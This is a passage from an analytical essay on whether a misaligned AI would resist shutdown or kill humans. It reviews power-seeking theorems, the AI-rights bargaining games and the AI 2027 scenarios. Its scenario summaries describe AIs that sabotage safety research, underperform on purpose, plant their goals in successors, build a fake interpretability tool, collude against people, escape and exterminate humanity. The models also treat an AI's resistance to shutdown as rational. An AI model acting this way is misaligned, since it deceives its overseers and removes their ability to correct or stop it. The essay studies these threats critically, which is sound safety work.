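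Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved something more limited in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For example, an agent might have to choose permanently between being switched off, living in room A and living in room B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in the other four. If there were 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 99 cases out of 100.

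The theorem generalises this kind of counting. Suppose one choice leaves an agent with at least as many options as another, in a precisely defined sense. Then, whatever the rewards are, at least half of the ways of shuffling them among the outcomes make the first choice at least as good as the second. That is much weaker than "almost all", and how far the share exceeds half depends on how many options there are.

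Turner and colleagues proved this for agents that always find the best possible plan in a world with a finite number of states. They warned that real systems rarely find the best plan and that designers try to choose good rewards. They also wrote that their results "do not mathematically prove" that a superintelligence would seek power.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed some of these conditions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extending the result to many agents that don't choose the best plan. The extended result mainly requires that changing such an agent's goal can redirect it to a different outcome.

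Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accounted for training by considering all the goals that would have led an agent to behave as it did while being trained. For example, if an agent learned to reach a coin at the end of each level of a video game, its goal might be to get the coin or only to reach the end of the level. Training doesn't constrain the value a goal assigns to situations the agent has never met, so many different goals are consistent with the agent's behavior in training.

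Krakovna and Kramar then placed the agent in a new situation where it could accept or avoid shutdown. If it can reach *n* other states that it can keep returning to, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is patient and has learned a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit, and that the agent encountered none of the states it can reach from the new situation during training.

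### Objections to counting goals

The assumption that training picks at random is the weakest of these. Turner (2024) turned against this kind of reasoning in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where he lists his own two papers among the irrelevant counting arguments. He gives the example of a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. Almost every rule that fits those 992 answers gets most of the other hundred million or so problems wrong. If training picked a rule at random, the network would almost certainly fail, but such networks learn to add.

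Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about people. A man who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but his kindness isn't a matter of luck, because his upbringing shaped his values, just as training shapes an AI's.

Thorstad also shows that the theorem depends heavily on how one describes shutdown. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so people could get rid of a dangerous AI by offering it Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will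 do.

These are strong objections to the claim that almost any AI would resist shutdown, but they weaken Saklakov's formulas much less, because the formulas apply to any AI that values its future in the way he describes, however it came to do so. People might also build such an AI on purpose. Turner still worries about people deliberately turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects.

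Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but thinks it is often of little use for prediction, because one cannot say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The precautionary argument is about such an agent, an AI that could take control of the world.

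Saklakov's model may not describe today's most advanced AIs. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), it is still an open question whether they internally represent shutdown as a bad outcome. Tests in which researchers threaten AIs with shutdown offer more direct evidence on this than the theorems do.

### Ending human control without killing

Saklakov's examples of confronting people include disabling the off switch, evading oversight and using force, so an AI could confront people without killing anyone. It could, for instance, copy itself to computers nobody could reach. The threshold of 48.75 is the most the AI would give up to be safe from shutdown, and among the methods that worked, it would prefer the one that required giving up the least.

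The same algebra can help compare killing people with guarding them. Suppose an AI with γ = 0.99 has taken over and guards people, who still have a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of overthrowing it, so its future is worth about 90.1 steps' reward instead of 99. It would kill people if doing so sacrificed less than 8.9 steps' reward compared with guarding them. If the chance is one in a million per step, killing them is worth sacrificing only about a hundredth of one step's reward. Christiano expected a powerful AI to reduce the risk even further.

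Patience can reverse the result. An AI with γ = 0.999999 would lose half the value of its future to the same one-in-a-million risk, because it cares about what happens millions of steps from now. It would give up about half a million steps' reward to remove the risk. This assumes the risk never falls. If the AI got better at guarding people as it grew, it would lose much less by letting them live.

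## Salib and Goldstein's proposal to make peace pay through AI rights

Saklakov's model leaves room for peace if people give up the off switch and the AI believes them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that an AI would have good reason to doubt such a promise. They propose instead giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, so that an AI would lose more by fighting people than it could win.

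Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for AIs of "moderate power", which people can't reliably control but which might lose a war against humanity. They think rights would make no difference if an AI could beat humanity without any risk: "We are dead either way." But they don't assume that every superintelligence would be that strong, and they think even a very capable one might gain by trading with people.

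### A game in which both sides attack

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that built it. Suppose the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The company gains by shutting down the first AI, and the courts and police will support the company. To avoid being shut down, the AI has reason to stop the company and anyone who might help it, which could include all of humanity.

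Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side chooses once, either to attack the other or to ignore it. Attacking means trying to permanently end the other side's power to pursue its goals, and ignoring means leaving it alone. People could attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI could attack by killing people or taking away their power.

| | People attack | People ignore |
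|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI: 1,000; people: 1,000 | AI: 5,000; people: 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI: 0; people: 5,000 | AI: 3,000; people: 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

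Salib and Goldstein made up the numbers, and only their order matters. They assume that the winner gets resources the loser would have used, that war destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than being attacked. They acknowledge that other games might fit, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Precaution explains only part of the result. The AI attacks hostile people to protect itself, but it would attack to take people's resources even if it were certain that nobody would ever shut it down.

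Nothing in the game requires the AI to kill anyone. Salib and Goldstein argue that each side should try to disable the other permanently, because a beaten enemy could regroup. An AI that killed one chief executive for trying to shut it down, for example, would then face a much larger group of people. But permanently taking away people's power would solve that problem just as well as killing them would.

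### Why threats and protection fall short

Threatening to punish the AI, as governments usually do to deter violence, wouldn't work because it already expects people to shut it down, and they can hardly threaten it with anything worse.

A right not to be shut down looks more promising. People could still make the AI work for them nearly all the time, but they couldn't delete it. In one version of the game, the AI's payoff under these terms is 1,500 if it obeys and only 1,000 if it fights, so it obeys, and people get 3,500.

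However, this fails if the numbers change slightly. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone and get 3,000, but then it would attack them. People also give something up for as long as they respect such a right, so the AI has reason to expect them to take it back eventually.

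### Making trade worth more than war

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use however it liked. Without an enforceable contract, each side would do best to take what the other offered and give nothing back. Courts solve this problem between people by making whoever breaks a contract pay damages.

Salib and Goldstein rely on many small contracts between people and AIs, each of which a court could enforce. A single contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because nobody would be left to sue the winner of a war. The AI would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. Corporations already have all these rights and also pursue their own goals.

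If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. An AI that expects people to keep trading at least that long has no reason to attack them. Rights can therefore remove the AI's motive to attack harmless people, but it would still attack as a precaution if it expected people to attack first.

Salib and Goldstein support this with research on people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade reduces violence, but neither side in these cases expected to outgrow its need for the other.

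The figure of 1,667 also depends on the odd assumption that an AI that attacks gets 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned by trading. A real AI would presumably keep its earnings, so it would compare the 5,000 with the trade still to come. To stay peaceful, it would need to expect at least 1,667 more exchanges at every point. If it knew when trade would end, it would attack once fewer than 1,667 exchanges remained. People who foresaw this would attack sooner, the AI would try to attack before they did, and peace might collapse at the start. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace requires a game with no fixed end.

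They are less convincing about an AI that values later rewards less than earlier ones. They write that such an AI would generally need more exchanges before trade beat war. But if γ, the discount factor in Saklakov's model, is 0.99 per exchange, then trading forever is worth only 3/(1 − 0.99), or 300. No number of exchanges would be worth 5,000 unless γ were above 0.9994. Larger gains from each exchange would make trade more attractive, so the AI's choice depends heavily on how much trade is worth compared with everything it could seize.

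Patience makes an AI more dangerous in Saklakov's model, but in Salib and Goldstein's argument it favours peace, partly because they treat victory as a one-time gain. But an AI that took over the world could go on using its resources for a very long time, and a patient AI would value that too. Its choice would then depend on whether an economy of AIs and people would be worth more to it than an economy of AIs alone.

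### Fear of being attacked first

With rights in place, peaceful trade is stable, but so is mutual attack, because neither side wants to be the only one not attacking. Salib and Goldstein think rational players would choose trade because its payoff is so much higher. That is true if trade is worth far more than 5,000. If it is worth 10,000, an AI should keep trading unless it thinks people are more than 83% likely to attack. But if trade is worth 5,100, a 10% chance that people will attack makes attacking the better choice.

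In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how such fears can grow. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to.

The same thing can happen in Salib and Goldstein's game. Suppose trade is worth 5,100 and people think there is a 10% chance that the AI is nervous enough to attack. They should then attack. An AI that knows what they think can work this out, so it should attack too, even if it was calm before. A 10% doubt is therefore enough to make war certain, although both sides would rather have traded.

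Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights before they can threaten anyone. People would be giving up free labour, which would be evidence that they meant to cooperate. Critics might worry that people could never take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AIs did something terrifying, people would probably unite against them, and the rights would not prevent this. That may reassure people, but it should worry an AI, because it would lose its protection just when people were most afraid of it.

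### Why a better deal may still fail

The political scientist James Fearon gave the general theory behind this problem in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War harms both sides, so there should be some way to divide what they are fighting over that both prefer to fighting. Fearon showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions, and asked why rational leaders would still fail to reach one.

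Suppose two equally strong sides want the same resources, and a war would destroy 20% of those resources. Each side has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 80%, so war would get each side 40% of the original total on average. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than war.

Fearon found two main reasons why rational sides might still fight. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff about them. The second is the commitment problem, where even a good deal is no use to a side that expects the other to break it.

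In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually bad between people and AIs. If both sides in the example thought they had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 56% from war, and no division could give both that much. Goldstein thinks the two sides would probably disagree about their chances, because nobody can turn an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war, and because people and AIs have never fought one. Some people may not even realize there is anyone to bargain with, and so assume they are certain to win.

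An AI could correct that mistake by showing how strong it is, but that would give people a reason to shut it down while they still could. An AI planning a treacherous turn has the same reason to hide its strength, so people might never learn that they should make it an offer.

### A deal that the AI can't trust

Commitment problems can cause war even when both sides fully know each other's strength. Suppose there are two periods, with a stake worth 1 in each. If the AI fights now, it has a 0.8 chance of winning the stakes in both periods, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. War now is therefore worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 1.5, to the AI.

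If the AI waits, people will build a rival that cuts the first AI's chance of winning to 0.3. People would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war in the second period, so fighting one would be worth 0.6 to them after subtracting the losses from fighting. They would have no reason to accept less than that, so the AI could get at most 0.4. Even if people gave it the whole stake in the first period, its total would be only 1.4, so it fights instead of waiting.

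Both sides would be better off with a different deal, such as one that gave the AI 1.6 over the two periods and left people 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 that war is worth to them. But people would have to let the AI have at least 0.6 in the second period, when they would be strong enough to hold it to 0.4. The AI has no reason to believe that they would let it have more than that.

If the rival cuts the AI's chance of winning only to 0.5, war in the second period is worth 0.4 to people, and the AI can get as much as 0.6. Its best deal is then worth 1.6, which is more than war, so peace is possible. The AI can make a deal if it expects its chance to stay above 0.4, but will fight if it expects its chance to fall below that.

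Goldstein applies this reasoning mainly to people's fear of AI. AIs are likely to become stronger as developers use more data and computing power, perhaps in sudden jumps, and they might also improve themselves. As people's relative power declines, they have reason to attack while they can still win. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to attack first. Goldstein compares people in this position to Germany in 1914, which some historians think went to war because it feared Russia's growing strength.

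In Soares's argument, the AI is the side that fears decline, because surviving humans could build a rival. Both sides could fear decline at once, since people might expect the AI to outgrow them while the AI expected them to replace it. Each side would then think it had to act soon.

Deals about the most dangerous things can be the hardest to make. Goldstein points out that if an AI agreed to have an off switch, it would become weaker, and people could then demand more from it. Likewise, if people let an AI improve itself, it could use its new strength to demand more from them. He suggests capping increases in AI abilities so that neither side expects the balance of power to change quickly. An AI that feared a rival would want people to accept a similar cap on whatever they built next, and would need a way to check that they complied.

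The AI would also need promises from many companies and countries. Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as one player, but a contract with one company does not bind its competitors, and a law in one country does not bind another. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that countries may fear falling behind each other, and that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make them quick to fight. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's theory to the same race and emphasizes commitment problems. A country with these fears would find it very hard to promise an AI never to build another.

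### If war starts, how far it goes

A war between people and an AI needn't kill everyone. Goldstein draws on another of Schelling's ideas, that enemies can limit a war without an agreement if there is an obvious place to stop, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and other weapons. Such limits often depend on the two sides being alike. For example, each side spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own.

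An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory, and its data centres might stand inside human cities, so it would have less to gain by sparing people. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a price list for military acts, which in this case might match each human city with a particular group of computers. A superintelligence probably wouldn't respect such a list if it could destroy the city and protect the computers. But Goldstein is writing about AIs with roughly human abilities, which might not be able to do both.

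### Whether rights would make an AI stronger

An AI with property rights could buy computing power, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI might trade peacefully until it became too strong to lose, and then attack. They reply that without rights the AI would attack anyway, so in their model granting rights would at worst delay a war.

Delaying a war could still leave people worse off. Suppose people have an even chance of winning a war now but would have none after the AI had grown rich. Rights would then make people safer only if they cut the chance of war by more than half. That is a reasonable hope if war is otherwise certain, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But if the chance of war without rights is only 10%, rights would have to bring it below 5%, and they might instead give a fairly harmless AI the means to become dangerous.

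Salib and Goldstein would reduce this risk by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI from investing in weapons or from improving itself without human oversight, and could require it to report how it uses its computing power. An AI with property and contracts would have something to lose, so fines and bans could deter it. The fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had done no harm yet. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AIs rights to privacy, to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves.

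These duties make sense if people are the ones who fear decline, but they could make things worse if the AI fears it instead. An AI that is forbidden to improve itself while companies go on building better ones can expect to become weaker than its competitors. Property rights would do little to reassure it if a rival could soon take its property. To make such an AI feel safe, the law would probably also have to restrict what companies could build.

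### What happens when human work is worthless

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become better than people at every task, but they argue that people could still find work because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of other work. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant needs a full hour.

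In the same way, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers, so that it could spend its own computing power on primes. This works if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need AI chips to live. But if it is short of energy, people are using something it needs. Salib and Goldstein concede that it would then do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

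They reply that a more powerful AI could remove the shortage, perhaps by inventing fusion reactors. But it could also build more chips, which would use the extra energy. The accountant example has another gap, because the lawyer can't replace her with a machine that costs less than she does. An AI that could build such machines would have no reason to hire people.

Even if human work stays valuable for decades, the AI may foresee a time when it won't be. If it can predict roughly when, the two sides are back in a game with a foreseeable end, and the peace could collapse long before then. Uncertainty about the date would help, since neither side would know when to expect the other to break the peace.

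### Keeping a promise after winning

Courts could not enforce a contract against an AI that could defeat the police and the army. Salib and Goldstein accept this, so they want people to keep the power to inflict serious losses on an AI that attacks them. They argue that an off switch could deter an AI even if it worked only some of the time. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Losing those chips might matter much more to the AI than to people, who could do most of their ordinary computing without them.

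A system like that would deter only an AI that couldn't disable it first. It would also be another threat to the AI, and an AI that learned of plans to build such a system might strike before the system was ready.

Rendall and colleagues mention the more hopeful possibility that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments to each other. If people could similarly verify an AI's promises, it might be able to bind itself before it took power. But an AI that didn't intend to keep its promises would have a strong reason to fake the proof, so people would need to be able to detect a fake.

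### Other proposals for deals

Some philosophers think that trying to control AIs would itself start the conflict. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that writers on AI risk had neglected the possibility that an AI might see people as a threat and deliberately try to eliminate them. That overstates the neglect, since Omohundro and Bostrom had both raised it. He has since developed the point into an argument against control. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, report his view that even a short period in which people and an AI could each harm the other might push them into war.

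Mossakowski and Grass would avoid this by treating a developing AI somewhat as parents treat a child. People would gradually reduce their control and negotiate with the AI as it became independent. This would give the AI less to fear from people. But each step would also shift power towards the AI, and people would have less and less to bargain with if its goals still conflicted with theirs.

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, proposes smaller deals with misaligned AIs that cannot yet take over. Such an AI can expect its developer to replace it soon, so it has little to gain by waiting. The developer could offer to reward it later if it revealed that it was misaligned or helped with safety research. The AI would still have to trust the developer to keep its promise, but it would have much less to lose than a superintelligence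 deciding whether to let people live.

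## The AI 2027 scenario, in which the AI waits before it kills

An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon could make a deal, as Stastny and his colleagues hope, or it could try to make sure that its replacement shares its goals. An AI tries this in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the "race" ending, which they thought the more likely of the scenario's two endings, an American company keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust, and everyone is dead less than three years later.

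AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It is still a story, and many of its details are guesses. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI has in the story. The story is useful mainly because writing it required explaining what the AI does at each stage and why.

### Why the AI stays where it is

By September 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research, gain influence and prevent people from shutting it down. A single copy doesn't mind being stopped, because the company stops and starts copies all the time, but the copies as a group try to survive, for much the same reasons a business does.

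Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which copies itself to other machines, and Sable, which escapes from its developer early on. Kokotajlo and Lifland think escaping would hurt an AI more than it helped, since somebody would probably notice eventually. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland adds that an escaped AI would soon fall behind. The leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so the AIs still there would become superintelligent first. An AI that stays can gain control of its company, and then of the government, because officials rely on the company.

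Agent-4 also has the job of designing its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 secretly gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 instead, by gathering power and eliminating potential threats.

This plan depends on Agent-4 being able to pass on its goals to its replacement. Lifland thinks an AI has the strongest reason to escape if it can't do this, because it would lose everything when replaced. Kokotajlo and Lifland give two more reasons an AI might escape: its copies outside could act without permission, and a company in a hurry might do little to fix the copies it still had.

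### Why nobody switches it off

In August 2027 the government and OpenBrain agree to set up an emergency system to shut down any data centre where someone detects suspicious activity. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that a rogue AI will escape and ally with a foreign power, but Agent-4 stays in its data centre and keeps working.

Agent-4 has been sabotaging safety research that might expose it, and OpenBrain's researchers notice. It does better on some of this work when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its intelligence to fail. Tools for detecting deceptive thoughts also raise alarms, though some of their alarms are false. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to its weaker predecessor. After somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4,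 because the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none of it appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which works in every test but reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. By December, officials with access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours a day and would feel helpless without it.

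In the scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it mostly keeps to the rules and continues to build trust. The off switch deters an early attack, but people use the extra time to give Agent-5 more power, so the delay makes them less safe.

### How it uses the race with China

China's leader offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises to supply better ones within months, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing.

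Both governments give their AIs military roles. They also create special zones, free of most regulation, where the AIs plan new factories. The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against people. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which an AI they designed together, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though the public believes it will serve both countries.

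Kokotajlo and his co-authors think their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 tells officials to do what they already wanted to do, and the race gives them a reason not to wait. People who distrust it end up without influence, so it never has to persuade them.

### Why it builds robots first

Lifland told AXRP that people lose their last real chance to regain control around the end of 2027. The AI doesn't kill them until mid-2030. In between, it spends much of its time building up industry, and by the end of 2028 the special economic zones are producing a million robots a month. Lifland says the AI waits because it wants to be extremely sure it can survive without people. RAND's study of whether an AI could kill everyone also examines this problem.

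Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that the AI loses very little by waiting. If it starts to colonise space a few years later, it gives up only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach. But if it attacks too early, people who still have nuclear weapons might stop it for good. Saklakov's model gives a similar result when an AI's chance of winning is rising quickly and it is unlikely to be shut down.

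The exact date is less well supported. Lifland said that he and his co-authors had not thought about it much. He also admitted that it may be odd for an AI to doubt that it can manage without people when it is so sure they won't take back control.

### How far this is killing as a precaution

By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 gets permission to build where people live. After about three months it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment". It releases biological weapons in major cities, which kill most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

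The stated motive for the killing is that people are in the way of factories and solar panels, much as they are in MIRI's arguments about resources and the side effects of industry. People are hardly a threat by then, since everyone knows that the AIs would win a fight and most people wouldn't resist. Soares's concern that people might build a rival hardly applies either, because Consensus-1 has replaced the only other superintelligence and controls the industry that people would need to build a new one.

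Precaution explains much more of what the AIs do in 2027. Agent-4 hides its goals, sabotages research and designs its own successor because people could still shut it down. These precautions work without killing anyone. The AI is never clearly in the position that the precautionary argument requires, because in 2027 it can't yet survive without the people who endanger it, and by 2030, when it can kill them all, they are no longer dangerous. The story counts against premise 6 because the AI deals with the threat from people by winning their trust.

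However, Agent-4 built Agent-5 to eliminate potential threats, and Consensus-1 partly serves the same interests. An AI with that goal might kill people even if they posed only a tiny danger. Lifland suggested on the AXRP podcast that an AI might kill people because their bodies were annoying or posed "a small risk".

Lifland doubts that killing everyone would be worthwhile for the AI. He thinks it could move everyone to Antarctica instead, with only a small delay to its building, and he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. It is also unclear why people are such an impediment, given how easily Consensus-1 gets permission to build around them.

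Kokotajlo and Lifland find it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care somewhat about people. In the story, it cares about something slightly different. By 2035 the Earth is home to engineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves", and they sit in offices all day, excitedly approving of the AI's research. These creatures are close to the improved imitation of humanity that Soares expected from an AI that cared a little.

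### Whether people could defend themselves

The attack in the story succeeds completely. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that this is unlikely. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and even aging by 2029, and a world that could develop those should also be much better at stopping disease.

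Buterin estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four. Telling people immediately that they were infected might cut it by a factor of three, and even a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so with these defences they would infect about one at most, and the outbreak would stop growing.

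An engineered disease might spread more easily than measles, and Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he points out that the defences don't have to work perfectly. An AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part.

This is a good argument against the attack in *AI 2027*, because Consensus-1 has almost everything it wants and would gain only some extra land and speed. The argument is weaker for an AI that expects people to shut it down soon. Defences like Buterin's also need not threaten an AI, since an air filter can't damage a data centre.

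Buterin sets three conditions for defences to protect most people. Some local authorities must control their own security without being controlled by the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks other AIs could help with the last two, by finding flaws in software before attackers do and by checking what a persuasive AI tells people. This would require each person to have an AI loyal to them.

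Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the race ending people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The AIs that could invent better defences are the ones planning to kill people, so they would leave out whatever might stop them. A small company might work out how to build a loyal AI in 2028, but that would be too late, and Agent-5 might hold the company back with regulations and distractions.

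Tom Davidson, who joined the discussion, thought people might notice if an AI held back good defences. OpenBrain could ask its AI and a group of human experts separately for the 50 most promising ideas. If the experts suggested an excellent idea that the AI had not listed, the company would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what such a gap meant. He compared them to members of the public who don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power but can't agree on whether its conduct is sinister or merely disappointing. He conceded that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted Agent-5 and wanted these defences.

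Kokotajlo also expected a real attack to be less tidy than the story, perhaps more like "a messy war" than a single strike. He and his co-authors kept the ending simple partly to save words. He also agreed that a friendly AI could foil any particular method of attack if it prepared carefully, but he feared that a friendly AI six months behind the hostile ones would lose. Davidson thought six months would matter less, because an AI would need years to build the robots and factories for a takeover.

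Kokotajlo's answer is convincing for the story as written, in which every superintelligence is misaligned. It does not rebut Buterin's objection for a world where at least one strong AI is on people's side.

### If several AIs compete

Steven Veld describes such a world in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind. One of them, Elaris Labs, builds Elara-3, an AI that actually wants what people want. Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in the original scenario and that the American government reacts somewhat more competently.

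Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may discover it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. In China it joins forces with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. When the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, the AI spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers to help governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries begin using it, and some let it control weapons.

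Even so, the two AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. They can't improve their odds by waiting, because America has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon be much stronger than they are. So they try to start a war. Iranian drones attack an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten to use nuclear weapons. America strikes back at Iran but goes no further.

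The AIs then offer to leave the Earth alone if Elara-3 lets them have three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but it accepts the deal because a war would kill so many people.

If an AI cares only about how much of the universe it gets, a 10% chance of winning everything is worth a tenth of the universe, and any reliable deal that offers more is better than an attack. The two AIs get far more than a tenth because Elara-3 and the people it represents fear a war more than the two AIs do. The AIs jointly design a new AI to enforce the deal on both sides. Until it is running, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and watch for hidden data centres and weapons.

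Elara-3 makes a strike on people less likely to succeed, and it can negotiate with the other AIs as a near equal. But competition also adds danger, because waiting is now too risky for Agent-4. In the original story Agent-4 sits quietly in its data centre in late 2027, while in this version it is trying to start a world war.

Having several AIs is not enough to protect people. In the original story, two superintelligences join forces against humanity. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, expected this to happen whenever several superintelligences were misaligned and none was aligned. Another commenter suggested that one AI might side with people in return for, say, 80% of all future resources, instead of sharing them with the other AIs. Thane Ruthenis replied that such a bargain would fail because of the commitment problem.

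The peaceful ending is also partly Veld's choice. He thinks the deal could plausibly collapse, in which case the two AIs would try to take over and a world war would follow. He chose the version where the deal holds, largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the story a little too fast and too optimistic, though he has seen similar events quite often in tabletop exercises.

### How the authors' dates have moved

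When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over the next nine months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

Since then the group's dates have moved earlier again. It now often forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's latest forecast moved its dates slightly earlier again, and estimated that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. At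 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months after OpenBrain's fictional one. The latest forecasts assume that governments do nothing to slow AI down.

In the story, OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months. Lifland expects this to take longer. His median estimate is two years, and he thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of it taking ten years or more. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that more time would help people develop defences. Slower progress would also force an AI like Agent-4 to hide its goals for longer while people could still shut it down.

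## RAND's study of whether an AI could kill everyone

The attack in *AI 2027* kills everyone. Premise 5 of the precautionary argument depends on whether an AI could do that, which RAND examined in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

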